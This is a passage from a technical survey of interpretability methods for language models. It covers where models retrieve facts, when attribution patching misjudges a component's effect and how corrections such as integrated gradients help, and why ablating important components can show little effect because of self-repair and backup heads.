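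Engineers still use tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Moir* (2026), a study of knowledge editing, selects a range of layers by their total tracing effect. It also reports that the peak in one Qwen3 model moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after the model was trained to follow instructions. Prompt wording can also move the peak. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location with three phrasings and found peaks at layers 12, 16 and 20. Three prompts are only an illustration, but the results fit the advice in *Where Identity Lives* (2026) to test separately whether a layer is causally involved in a behaviour and whether it is the right place to edit.

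### Factual recall in newer models

Other methods support the broadest part of the claim, that models retrieve much of what they need about a subject while processing its name, well before the last layers. The evidence that MLPs do most of this retrieval is good for several model families and disputed for one. The evidence that facts sit in a particular middle layer is poor.

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, repeated causal tracing in Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and two diffusion language models, which fill in masked words instead of generating text from left to right. In all four, they found the main early site in the early-to-middle MLPs at the subject's last token. The diffusion models had weaker and more spread-out peaks, even on facts that both kinds of model predicted with equal confidence.

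In the diffusion models, Park and Jo also tried a gradient-based estimate and zero ablation, neither of which adds noise to the subject. Both ranked the layers much as tracing did (correlations of 0.90 to 0.98). This is good evidence that the site isn't just a product of noise, though the correlations are less impressive than they look because all three methods used ten-layer windows, and neighbouring windows share nine layers. The match with the best layers to edit was much less dependable, at 0.98 for one diffusion model and 0.33 for the other, so Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by trial.

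The role of the MLPs is less certain in Qwen models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) found that restoring early MLPs mattered most in GPT and Llama models, while early attention mattered more in Qwen2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model built on it. But holding those attention layers in their corrupted state, as in the original MLP test, barely reduced the effect. Choe and colleagues attribute this to a weakness of the test, and report that zeroing the layers' outputs again suggested that attention mattered more.

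Alternatively, the attention layers may be sufficient to restore the answer without being necessary. Window size could also explain why Park and Jo found only a secondary role for attention in the larger Qwen model. Their ten-layer windows favour contributions spread over many layers, and the attention effect in the small Qwen model was concentrated in one layer.

The most detailed recent test, reported in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026), uses no noise. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg used prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", with "Bill Gates" as the alternative subject. They first looked for the earliest layer at which they could freeze the subject's representation and still get "German". They then searched for a minimal set of layers up to that point, replacing the activations in the skipped layers with those from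 the other subject.

| Average over 2,000 facts | Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | Qwen3 8B (36 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Layer at which the subject's representation suffices | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Layers needed up to that point | 4.9 | 7.0 |
| Facts for which at least one layer could be skipped | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with another working set of layers | 80.1% | 82.7% |

Retrieval finished in roughly the first quarter of each network, so "early" describes its location better than "middle". Most facts also needed several layers. Hochman and colleagues call the view that facts sit in specific MLP layers "simplistic and misleading". They have strong evidence that retrieval takes several steps but weaker evidence that it jumps between distant layers, especially in Llama, where the average fact needed nearly every layer up to the stopping point.

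Hochman and colleagues suggest that edits succeed by changing any step the computation needs, whether or not the fact is stored there. The alternative sets of layers would also help explain why edits work in so many places. These sets were longer and ended deeper, at layer 13.9 on average in Llama. But the average endpoint moved to layer 17.7 when Hochman and colleagues filled the skipped layers with the subject's own earlier representation instead of another subject's. They don't know whether the model uses these deeper sets of layers when nobody intervenes.

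## When does attribution patching misjudge a component?

Attribution patching estimates the effect of a patch without carrying it out. It assumes the output changes linearly with the activation, so it is inaccurate where the true response is nonlinear. The error can lead researchers to overlook an important component or treat a minor one as decisive.

### The estimate

Researchers accept this risk because patching every component of a large model takes too long. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, treat each neuron at each token position as a separate component. DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion such components for a 1,024-token prompt. At ten runs a second, patching them all would take more than eight years.

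Attribution patching uses a gradient instead. Let M be the score, such as the logit difference, and let a and a′ be a component's activations on the clean and corrupted prompts. A noising patch changes the score by M(a′) − M(a), where M(a′) is the score when the clean run continues with a′ in place of a. The gradient ∇M(a) lists how fast the score changes as each number in a changes. If the score kept changing at those rates all the way to a′, the effect would be

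M(a′) − M(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∇M(a)

The dot means multiplying each number's change by its rate and adding the results. For instance, if a head's output moves from (2, 1) to (0, 3) and the rates are 0.5 and −0.25, the estimated effect is −2 × 0.5 + 2 × (−0.25) = −1.5.

A forward pass on each prompt gives a and a′ for every component. One backward pass, the procedure that training uses to compute gradients, gives ∇M(a) for all of them at once. Li and Subramani do the remaining arithmetic in a single line of code.

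The estimate from attribution patching is exact if everything between the component and the score is linear. Otherwise, the gradient can differ greatly between the clean and corrupted runs. Noising uses the gradient from the clean run and denoising uses the one from the corrupted run, so they can give very different estimates for the same pair of prompts.

### Saturated attention

An attention head computes a score for each token and turns the scores into attention weights with the softmax function. If only one score changes, the weight on that token follows an S-shaped curve, the sigmoid:

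σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here x is the token's score minus a constant that depends on the other scores. Suppose the model's output equals this weight. The table compares the true change with the estimate, which is the slope at the starting point times the change in x.

| Change in x | True change in weight | Slope at the start | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to −2 | −0.88 | 0.0025 | −0.02 |
| −2 to 6 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 0.84 |
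| 0 to 6 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.50 |

At x = 6, the head already gives the token 99.8% of its attention. The curve is almost flat there (the weight is "saturated"), so the estimate misses nearly all of the effect. Starting from the other end, the estimate is almost right for the same change. A researcher could therefore find the component negligible when noising and important when denoising. In the last row, the estimate is three times too large and exceeds 1, the most a weight can rise.

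Kramár and colleagues found this kind of error in Pythia-12B on a prompt asking which country a city is in. Many of the components the estimate wrongly ranked low were queries and keys, the vectors an attention head multiplies together to get its scores. Patching them often changed an attention weight considerably, which is consistent with saturation.

Their fix calculates the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the steps after them. In the first row of the table, it would use the true change of −0.88. Doing this for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two extra forward passes. It can't correct errors that arise later in the network where the gradient is near zero.

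Softmax can also make a gradient small by moving attention between tokens. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) proves that the gradient of a token's score can be close to zero even when the output depends strongly on the token's weight. If two tokens carry the same information, lowering one token's score moves attention to the other, and the output barely changes. Actually patching that score would also change the output very little, so the estimate may be right about the patch, but it would be wrong to conclude that the information doesn't matter.

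### Effects that cancel

A component affects the output directly, through what it adds to the residual stream, and indirectly, through later components that read the stream. If the two effects nearly cancel, a small error in either one can make the estimated total badly wrong.

Suppose a component's direct effect is 1.00 and its indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, so the component looks a tenth as important as it is.

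Kramár and colleagues' second repair, GradDrop, blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, repeats the estimate for each layer, adds up the absolute values and divides by the number of layers minus one. Suppose a model has 12 layers and the indirect effect above runs entirely through one later layer. Blocking that layer gives 1.00, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.01. The result is 1.10/11 = 0.10. The exact match is a coincidence, but the estimate is no longer close to zero. GradDrop needs a backward pass for every layer, so it takes more compute than the attention repair.

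To check whether cancellation was the cause, Kramár and colleagues looked at the three missed neurons for which GradDrop helped most. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, so indirect effects must have cancelled most of the direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

AtP* is attribution patching with both repairs. In Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, even unrepaired attribution patching found the most important components with less compute than the other shortcuts tested, such as patching random groups of components. On two simple pairs of prompts in Pythia-12B, AtP* still missed a small minority of the important components. Cancellation also mattered less over many prompts, because it depends on each prompt's details. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend both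 repairs for a single pair of prompts. For many prompts, they recommend only the attention repair for parts of attention heads, and unrepaired attribution patching for neurons.

They worry more about missed components than about false alarms, because researchers patch only the top-ranked components, which exposes false alarms but not misses. To get a statistical upper bound on the largest effect the estimate missed, they patch random subsets of components and compare the results from subsets that include a given component with the results from those that don't.

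### Can poor estimates find good circuits?

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied the estimate to edges, a method called edge attribution patching. For an edge between two components, the change in activation comes from the sender and the gradient from the receiver's input. Syed, Rager and Conmy rank edges by the absolute size of the estimate and keep the top ones as the circuit.

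On the docstring task, attribution patching's estimates agreed poorly with true patching. A linear fit to the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in true effects (R² = 0.27). Across three tasks, however, attribution patching was better on average than ACDC, which uses real patching, at recovering circuits that earlier researchers had worked out by hand. ACDC did better on one of the three tasks when it used KL divergence.

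Both results can hold because choosing a circuit requires only a good ranking. Suppose five edges have true effects of 0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, and the estimates are correct except for the last, which is 10. The R² is only 0.36, but the order is perfect, so choosing the top three still gives the right edges. The plot for the docstring task contained outliers of this kind. On those edges, the response changed steeply at first and then levelled off as the activation was moved gradually from clean to corrupted, as in the last row of the sigmoid table.

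The two results also use different standards. R² compares the estimates with true patching effects, while circuit recovery compares them with circuits that people found, which Syed and colleagues acknowledge are imperfect. A method can therefore recover these circuits well without estimating patching effects accurately. Running ACDC, which uses real patching, on the edges that attribution patching had kept gave better results than attribution patching alone.

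The fitted line has a slope of only 0.531 because the estimates agree weakly with the true effects. Syed and colleagues also infer from this slope that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are, which doesn't follow. The slope of an ordinary least-squares line is the correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations. An R² of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, so the ratio is about 1.02, and the estimates and the true effects vary by nearly the same amount.

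### Averaging the slope along the path

A single slope misleads when the curve bends, so another remedy is to measure the slope at several points between a and a′ and take the average. This method is known as integrated gradients:

effect ≈ (a′ − a) · (average of ∇M at m points between a and a′)

With enough points, the result for a single component closely matches the true patching effect, because adding up a curve's slopes along a path gives its total change. When the sigmoid's input moves from 6 to −2, five evenly spaced points, including the start but not the end, give −0.78. The true value is −0.88, and the single slope gave −0.02. When the input moves from 0 to 6, five points give 0.65, compared with a true value of 0.50 and a single-slope estimate of 1.50.

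Even a single gradient can improve the estimate if it is taken at the midpoint. The midpoint slope gives −0.84 for the first move and 0.27 for the second. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that estimates from midpoint gradients came close to the true patching effect. When each pair of prompts is used in both directions and the curve bends only gently, the usual starting-point estimate has about twice the error of the midpoint estimate, with the opposite sign.

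*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) combined integrated gradients with edge attribution patching and tested the result on six tasks in GPT-2 small, where five integration points were enough. The resulting circuits were at least as faithful as those from the single-gradient method, and more faithful on many tasks, though circuits from true patching sometimes beat both. Despite these differences in faithfulness, circuits from both gradient methods shared most of their components with reference circuits, so high overlap didn't guarantee that a circuit could do the task.

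Averaging also makes KL divergence usable as the score. The clean model's divergence from itself is zero, the lowest possible value, so the gradient in the clean run is zero for every component. An estimate from that gradient alone would rank every component as irrelevant. Averaging avoids this by including gradients from points partway to the corrupted input, where the gradient is no longer zero.

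To save time, Hanna and colleagues blend the embeddings of the two prompts and run the model on the blend, which moves all the components at once. The average slope accurately describes this joint change rather than the effect of patching one component. For example, if the output is the product of two components, each 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, patching either component alone lowers the output by 1. When both move together, each gets credit for half of the total drop, or 0.5.

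The choice of points along the path also matters. *EAP-GP* (2025) points out that flat stretches can fill much of the straight path between two activations, and it uses a path that follows the steepest gradient instead. For a single component, the average would still be accurate despite flat stretches if it used enough points. With only five, several can land where the curve is flat and too few where it is steep.

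### Where does the error arise?

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, split the error of attribution patching into two parts. With δ = a′ − a, the true effect is

M(a + δ) − M(a) = δ · ∇M(a) + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

The first term is the usual estimate. H is the Hessian, a table of how each slope changes as each number in *a* changes, so the second term measures how the response curves. The remainder grows with the cube of the patch's size. Zhang and Wang add the second term to the estimate. Computing it takes one extra backward pass, because it requires only the product Hδ, not the full Hessian.

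The table gives the median error in Pythia-410M, as a share of the true effect, with and without this correction.

| Component | Attribution patching | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head outputs | 4.1% | 1.1% |
| Neurons, before the activation function | 35.2% | 11.7% |
| Neurons, after the activation function | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Residual stream | 45.4% | 13.6% |

Zhang and Wang conclude that most of attribution patching's error comes from nonlinearity downstream of the patched component, not at the component. This must be true for attention heads, because a head's output enters the residual stream through a linear map, so any nonlinearity comes later.

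For neurons, the results in Kramár and colleagues' own table suggest the opposite. A neuron applies a fixed activation function to its input. Kramár and colleagues note that patching just before or just after this function is the same intervention, so the true effect is the same. Yet the error is about eight times larger when the gradient passes through the function. Most of that larger error must therefore come from the neuron's own activation function.

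Zhang and Wang argue against local causes because correcting for the activation function's curvature alone gave errors above 750%. But the correction they describe, ½f″(z)δ², where f is the activation function and z its input, omits a factor for how strongly the score depends on the neuron's output. This puts the correction on the wrong scale, so its failure is weak evidence about where the nonlinearity arises. In any case, it is better to take the gradient after the activation function.

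Attribution patching estimates the effects of whole layers less accurately than those of heads, perhaps because replacing a layer's output is a bigger change. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution patching with true patching on 100 pairs of indirect object prompts. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006, so the estimates did not show which layers mattered.

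Their own method raised the correlation to 0.956 with the same number of passes. It treats some quantities as constants in the backward pass, including the attention weights and the factor that rescales the residual stream. This removes much of the noise, but a component then gets no credit for changing where a later head attends. The S-inhibition heads in the indirect object circuit work by making such changes, so the high correlation for MLP outputs does not guarantee that the method would find heads like these.

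### How well does a second-order correction work?

For the sigmoid's move from 6 to −2, a second-order correction changes the estimate only from −0.02 to −0.10, because the curve's bend, like its slope, is tiny at the saturated end. For the move from 0 to 6, the correction changes nothing, because the curve switches from bending upwards to bending downwards at 0, which makes the second-order term zero there.

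Zhang and Wang's multi-step version divides the patch into K equal steps and applies the correction at each one. The bound on the remaining error shrinks with the square of K. With five steps, the sigmoid estimates become −0.92 and 0.51, both close to the true values.

The next table shows the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. Here the integrated gradients are computed by moving one head at a time, over ten points.

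| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |

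Integrated gradients would have taken about 25 GPU-days per task in Llama-3.1-8B, because each of the model's 1,024 heads needs its own path. In Pythia-410M, the one-step correction made the estimates worse. Zhang and Wang explain that the single step overshot because the patch was so large.

Some of the error seems to come from something other than approximation. With enough points, integrated gradients for a single head must converge on the true effect. In Pythia-410M, however, the error was 17.3% with 10 points and 18.5% with 35. In Gemma-2-2B, two quite different methods both had errors near 41%. The size of the patch can't explain an error that more points don't reduce. The estimates and the true patching may differ in some other way, such as exactly what they replace.

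A correction matters most for components near the cutoff for a circuit. In GPT-2 small, head L4H11 had the seventh-largest true effect on the indirect object task, at 0.765. Attribution patching estimated its effect at 0.174 and ranked it 27th, so a circuit of the 20 top-ranked heads would have excluded it. The one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. But attribution patching had already found 19 of the true top 20 heads, and the correction barely changed the overall ranking.

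Zhang and Wang also use the second-order term as a warning. Their reliability score is the absolute size of this term divided by that of the first-order estimate. L4H11 scored 1.32, above their suggested threshold of 0.3. In a test on heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, that threshold flagged 40% of components and caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off. Correcting only flagged components can still save time. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, doing so with a lower threshold of 0.1 kept 97% of the improvement from correcting every component and used 28% of the computation.

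An estimate can be inaccurate even when its reliability score is low. With the sigmoid, the score is zero for the move from 0 to 6, although the estimate is three times too large. The score is about 4 for the move from 6 to −2, which correctly flags that estimate as unreliable.

The accuracy of the estimate also depends on the replacement value. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, the median error was 13.2% with zeros and 4.9% with activations from other prompts. In Pythia-410M the order was reversed, with errors of 9.4% for zeros and 13.3% for activations from other prompts.

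Zhang and Wang also tested GIM, which removes from the gradient the effect of attention moving between tokens. It was less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. This fits the earlier example of two tokens with the same information. A real patch lets attention move, so an estimate that leaves out this movement does not measure the effect of the same patch.

### Correcting estimates with a few real patches

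Another approach is to actually patch a few components and use the errors in their estimates to correct the others. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that on a single prompt, the errors of many components have the same sign. Their method, Guided-AP, patches a small sample of components chosen from across the whole range of estimates. It then adds the sample's median error to every estimate it hasn't checked, and uses its remaining patches on the components with the largest estimates.

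In Gemma-2-9B, where each MLP layer has 14,336 neurons, 256 real patches per layer reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with a method that spent the same running time only on the neurons with the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates, the total error nearly doubled on two of the three tasks.

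This improves the estimated effect sizes more than the localization. Adding the same number to every unchecked estimate can't change their order unless a researcher ranks them by absolute value. Both methods also found nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest effects.

Attribution patching's errors can be corrected separately for each component when they recur across prompts. Zhang and colleagues measured its error for each attention head on one set of factual prompts, then used these errors to correct the heads' estimated average effects on new prompts. This reduced the error in the averages by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models, without any real patching on the new prompts.

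On the indirect object task in Qwen2.5-7B, the same procedure raised the error by 52%, probably again because the sample was unrepresentative. The researchers had patched heads mainly on prompts where the estimates were large, and the errors on those prompts may not have been typical of the errors on the others.

### Robot models

Good agreement in one model doesn't guarantee it in another, even for similar models on the same task. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. The researchers altered the instructions, for example by replacing words with synonyms, reversing "left" and "right" or deleting the text. They then patched the attention output of selected layers in the part of each model that generates movements, and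 measured how far the predicted movement was from a recorded demonstration.

The correlation between estimated and true effects was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 for π0.5, which was indistinguishable from chance. The estimates for π0.5 were generally too small, especially in early layers, where more of the network lies between the patch and the output.

Attribution patching made its worst errors where it got the direction of an effect wrong. At several layers of π0.5, it estimated an effect close to zero or slightly positive, while real patching showed a strongly negative one. These cases don't fully explain the poor agreement between the two methods, because leaving them out raised the correlation only to 0.097. The rank correlation rose more, from 0.097 to 0.251, but was still weak.

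Wulff and Cangelosi used the same unit of analysis and the same kinds of altered instruction for both models, so knowing these choices would not have helped predict which model would give reliable estimates. The models differ in how language reaches the part that generates movements, but they also differ in other ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. Checking attribution patching only on GR00T N1.7 would not have revealed that it gets the sign wrong in π0.5.

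## Why can removing an important component change almost nothing?

GPT-2 small still did the indirect object task well when Wang and colleagues ablated any single MLP layer except the first, but it can't do the task with all of those later layers ablated at once. The effect of ablating a component depends on which other components are still working, so ablating components one at a time can miss some that matter a great deal.

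### Either component, or both

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes circuits as combinations of three arrangements. In an OR, either of two components is enough to produce the behaviour, in an AND, both are needed, and in an ADDER, each contributes its own share. The table shows how much of the behaviour disappears after removing components from a clean run, and how much returns after restoring them in a corrupted run. The ADDER column assumes equal shares.

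| Intervention | A or B | A and B | A plus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove A | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Remove B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Remove both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Restore A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Restore B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Restore both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove B when A is already gone | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the OR column, the effects of removing each component alone add up to 0, although removing both destroys the behaviour. In the AND column, they add up to 2, which counts the same behaviour twice. Restoring one component at a time produces the opposite errors, with effects that add up to 2 for OR and 0 for AND. The single effects add up to the joint effect only in the ADDER column.

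Automatic searches have the same problem. ACDC ablates one edge at a time. If two edges form an OR pair, meaning either one is enough to produce the output, ACDC discards the first one it tests because removing it doesn't change the output. The second edge is then essential, so ACDC keeps it. Only the order of the search determines which edge ends up in the circuit.

Chen and colleagues looked for these arrangements in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. They searched for a circuit once by noising and once by denoising, then labelled edges that only noising found as AND, edges that only denoising found as OR, and edges that both found as ADDER. Removing two AND edges that lead to the same component did about as much harm as removing one, while removing two such ADDER edges did much more harm than removing one. Removing a single OR edge did little, but the labelling almost guarantees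 that result. Better evidence comes from an earlier analysis of the circuit, which had assigned a function to each head. The OR edges leading to a component nearly always came from heads with the same function, while AND edges tended to come from heads with different ones.

Testing every combination of components would reveal all these arrangements, but *n* components have 2^n subsets. The 26 heads of the indirect object circuit have about 67 million subsets, and all 144 heads of the model have about 2 × 10^43. Wang and colleagues therefore tested a sample of subsets, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and comparing the results. Tests on random subsets and whole classes of heads suggested that the circuit was complete. However, a search designed to find large discrepancies found subsets for which the circuit's and the model's logit differences were as much as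 3.09 apart, or 87% of the model's original logit difference.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

To check that they hadn't missed any similar heads, Wang and colleagues also ablated at once all three name movers, the heads that copy the answer to the output. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had begun to do the copying. Wang and colleagues picked out the eight with the strongest direct influence on the output and called them backup name movers. Four of them look much like name movers even in the intact model, while the others normally behave differently. Researchers call it self-repair when later parts of a network compensate in this way.

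Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the experiment. Ablating the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backup heads' direct contribution to it rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To test whether this rise was limiting the damage, they ablated the name movers again while holding the backup heads at their normal outputs. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Ablating the name movers and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

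Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads develop because of dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so favors redundancy. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one whole layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. Before and after each ablation, they measured how much every layer added directly to the logit of the model's top answer.

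*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) found that when an attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer often contributed more than before, which the paper called the Hydra effect. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the preferred answer, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, the two changes together restored about 70% of what the answer's logit had lost. At layer 23 of 32, the ablated layer's direct contribution accounted for 92% of the variation in how later layers responded.

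McGrath and colleagues use two toy models to show why a small effect is hard to interpret. Let *u* be a component's normal output and *x* its actual output, and let a later component add f to it, so that the result is y = x + f:

- Erasure: f = −x. The result is 0 whatever the first component does.
- Self-repair: f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise. The later component does nothing until something disturbs the first one.

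Setting *x* to 0 leaves *y* unchanged under both erasure and self-repair. The first component never had a net effect under erasure, whereas under self-repair it produced the whole result until a substitute took over.

### Self-repair on ordinary text

These early studies used narrow sets of prompts, and McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, resampled single attention heads on ordinary text, using up to a million tokens and models from several families. They defined

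self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 directly but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Each head was examined on the 2% of tokens where its direct contribution was largest. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating the head improved the prediction.

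Part of this self-repair comes from the rescaling step at the end of the network, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Ablating a head usually makes the stream shorter, so everything left in it grows when the network rescales it. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the rescaling enlarges the rest by 2%. The new logit is (15 − 0.5) × 1.02 = 14.79, a drop of 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution, though they consider this only a rough guide. How often ablation enlarges the rest of the stream also depends on the replacement value. For one head in Pythia-160M, it did so on 91% of the tokens with resampled activations, 99% with means and 100% with zeros.

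They traced another part to small groups of MLP neurons that normally counteract the head and do so less when it is ablated. In Llama-7B, a single neuron could make up for 10% of one head's contribution on more than 40% of the tokens examined. The neurons responsible varied between prompts.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) had already reported attention heads that behave this way. One head in GPT-2 small lowers the score of a word if earlier layers predict it and it has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for instance, it makes a second "love" less likely. On the indirect object task, this head and a similar one lower the score of the correct name. Ablating the name movers weakens the prediction of that name, so the two heads suppress it less. They account for 39% of the self-repair on that task.

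The backup heads instead attend less to a name while the name movers are copying it, and more once the copying stops. Given this variety of mechanisms, Rushing and Nanda thought that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

### Ablations as doses

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that later components always respond in proportion to the signal from an earlier one, and that nothing new switches on after an ablation. A single ablation can't distinguish a proportional response from a switch, because it adds only one measurement to that of the normal run, and a straight line fits any two points.

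Ahmad and colleagues gave four language models true and false statements and asked for a verdict. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. Let *a* be a neuron's activation on one statement and a′ its activation on the partner, with midpoint m = (a + a′)/2 and difference Δ = a′ − a. Overwriting the activation with a value *v* then gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

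A dose of 1 is the normal activation, and a dose of −1 is the partner's. At a dose of 0, the activation is halfway between the two and carries no information about which statement the model was given.

The data determine the dose in zero, mean and resampling ablation. Suppose the neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Zero ablation gives the true statement a dose of 2(2 − 0)/(−2) = −2, which goes further than swapping in the false statement's activation. The false statement gets a dose of +2, which doubles its signal even though ablation is meant to remove it. If the activations were 2.1 and 1.9, the doses would be −20 and +20. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average but not for every pair, and the dose from resampling depends on which prompt the researcher draws.

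The next step was to measure how later directions respond to the dose. A direction here is a fixed vector that a neuron or head adds to the residual stream in varying amounts. Its contribution E is the amount by which the logit difference between the right and wrong verdicts falls when the researchers give the direction the value it takes on the partner statement. The proposed law is

E(λ) = own + γλ

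where "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the earlier neuron and γ is a constant slope. Ahmad and colleagues call a direction with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay.

With invented values of own = 1 and γ = −3, the direction contributes −2 in the normal run, opposing the right verdict, and +1 at a dose of 0. Own and γ are the same in both runs. The contribution changes sign because a dose of 0 removes the negative effect of γ. A researcher who had only these two measurements might conclude instead that the direction had switched roles to repair the damage.

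In each model, one or two neurons accounted for a little over half of the verdict. Of the 81 later directions that these neurons could influence, 68 followed the law, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 explained 65% to 91% of the variation at new doses of ½ and −½, depending on the model. Slopes also tended to be steeper when the model's weights connected the two components more directly (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82). In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads tested on the indirect object task followed the law, all as counterweights.

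The count of 68 is weaker evidence for a straight line than it seems, because a direction was counted if its slope was reliably different from zero. The evidence for the shape comes from the new doses, and Ahmad and colleagues point out that other smooth curves would fit those too. The response levels off beyond a dose of −1, so the law doesn't cover the extreme doses that zero ablation can produce. Apart from the indirect object task, they tested only True or False verdicts read from a single token. They also chose directions whose output vectors favour or suppress words related to truth, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may not hold for other directions.

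### One cause or several?

The dose account could explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda observed, since the same ablation gives every prompt a different dose. It also fits the backup heads better than the idea that they stay inactive until needed. Gong and colleagues found that these heads already promoted the correct name before any ablation, and that their contribution grew step by step as more name movers were ablated. "Opposition" is therefore a poor word for what they do, since a negative slope only means that they promote the correct name less while the name movers are working.

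But a proportional response from later components can't be the whole explanation. In Pythia-160M, the attention heads and MLP of each layer run in parallel, so only the final rescaling comes after a head in the last layer. Rushing and Nanda still measured self-repair there. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the changes they checked to rescaling, far below the earlier 30%. The difference may be because swapping in a partner's activation changes the length of the residual stream less than using zeros or activations from unrelated text. The evidence so far supports at least two causes, and their relative contributions probably depend on the ablation method.

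A small ablation effect means different things depending on whether cancellation or backup causes it. If later components cancel most of what a head writes, the ablation correctly measures a small net effect, even though the head writes a large output. But the ablation may miss a large net effect in the intact model if a backup takes over once the head is removed. The same kind of cancellation can also mislead gradient estimates.

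### When the test data hide the effect

An ablation can also appear harmless because the test is too easy. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of opening and closing parentheses. Every training string was either correctly nested, such as (()), or had unequal numbers of each. A model could get every answer right by checking the nesting or by comparing the number of opening and closing parentheses. Strings such as ))(( show which rule a model follows, because the numbers match but the nesting is wrong.

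Li and colleagues then forced every head to spread its attention equally over all previous tokens. This lowered accuracy on familiar kinds of strings by only 0.6% on average. On the unfamiliar strings, accuracy changed substantially, falling in models with heads that pick out nesting errors and rising in models with another kind of head that also tracks nesting but interferes with the rule. The effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings were only weakly correlated (0.24).

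One proposed explanation is that backup circuits compensate on familiar data but become unreliable elsewhere. Another possibility is that the ablation left counting intact, since an equal average over all the tokens shows what share of them are opening parentheses. Counting is enough for the familiar strings, so a model could lose its nesting rule without making more mistakes on them. On either explanation, a harmless ablation is weak evidence that a mechanism doesn't matter.

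Testing on unfamiliar data doesn't always reveal a hidden effect of ablation. Li and colleagues trained models to turn English statements into questions, then ablated heads that attend to the main verb's auxiliary, such as "does". The models' behaviour on unfamiliar sentences was essentially unchanged, even though whether a model had such heads predicted which grammatical rule it would follow.

### Ablating components together

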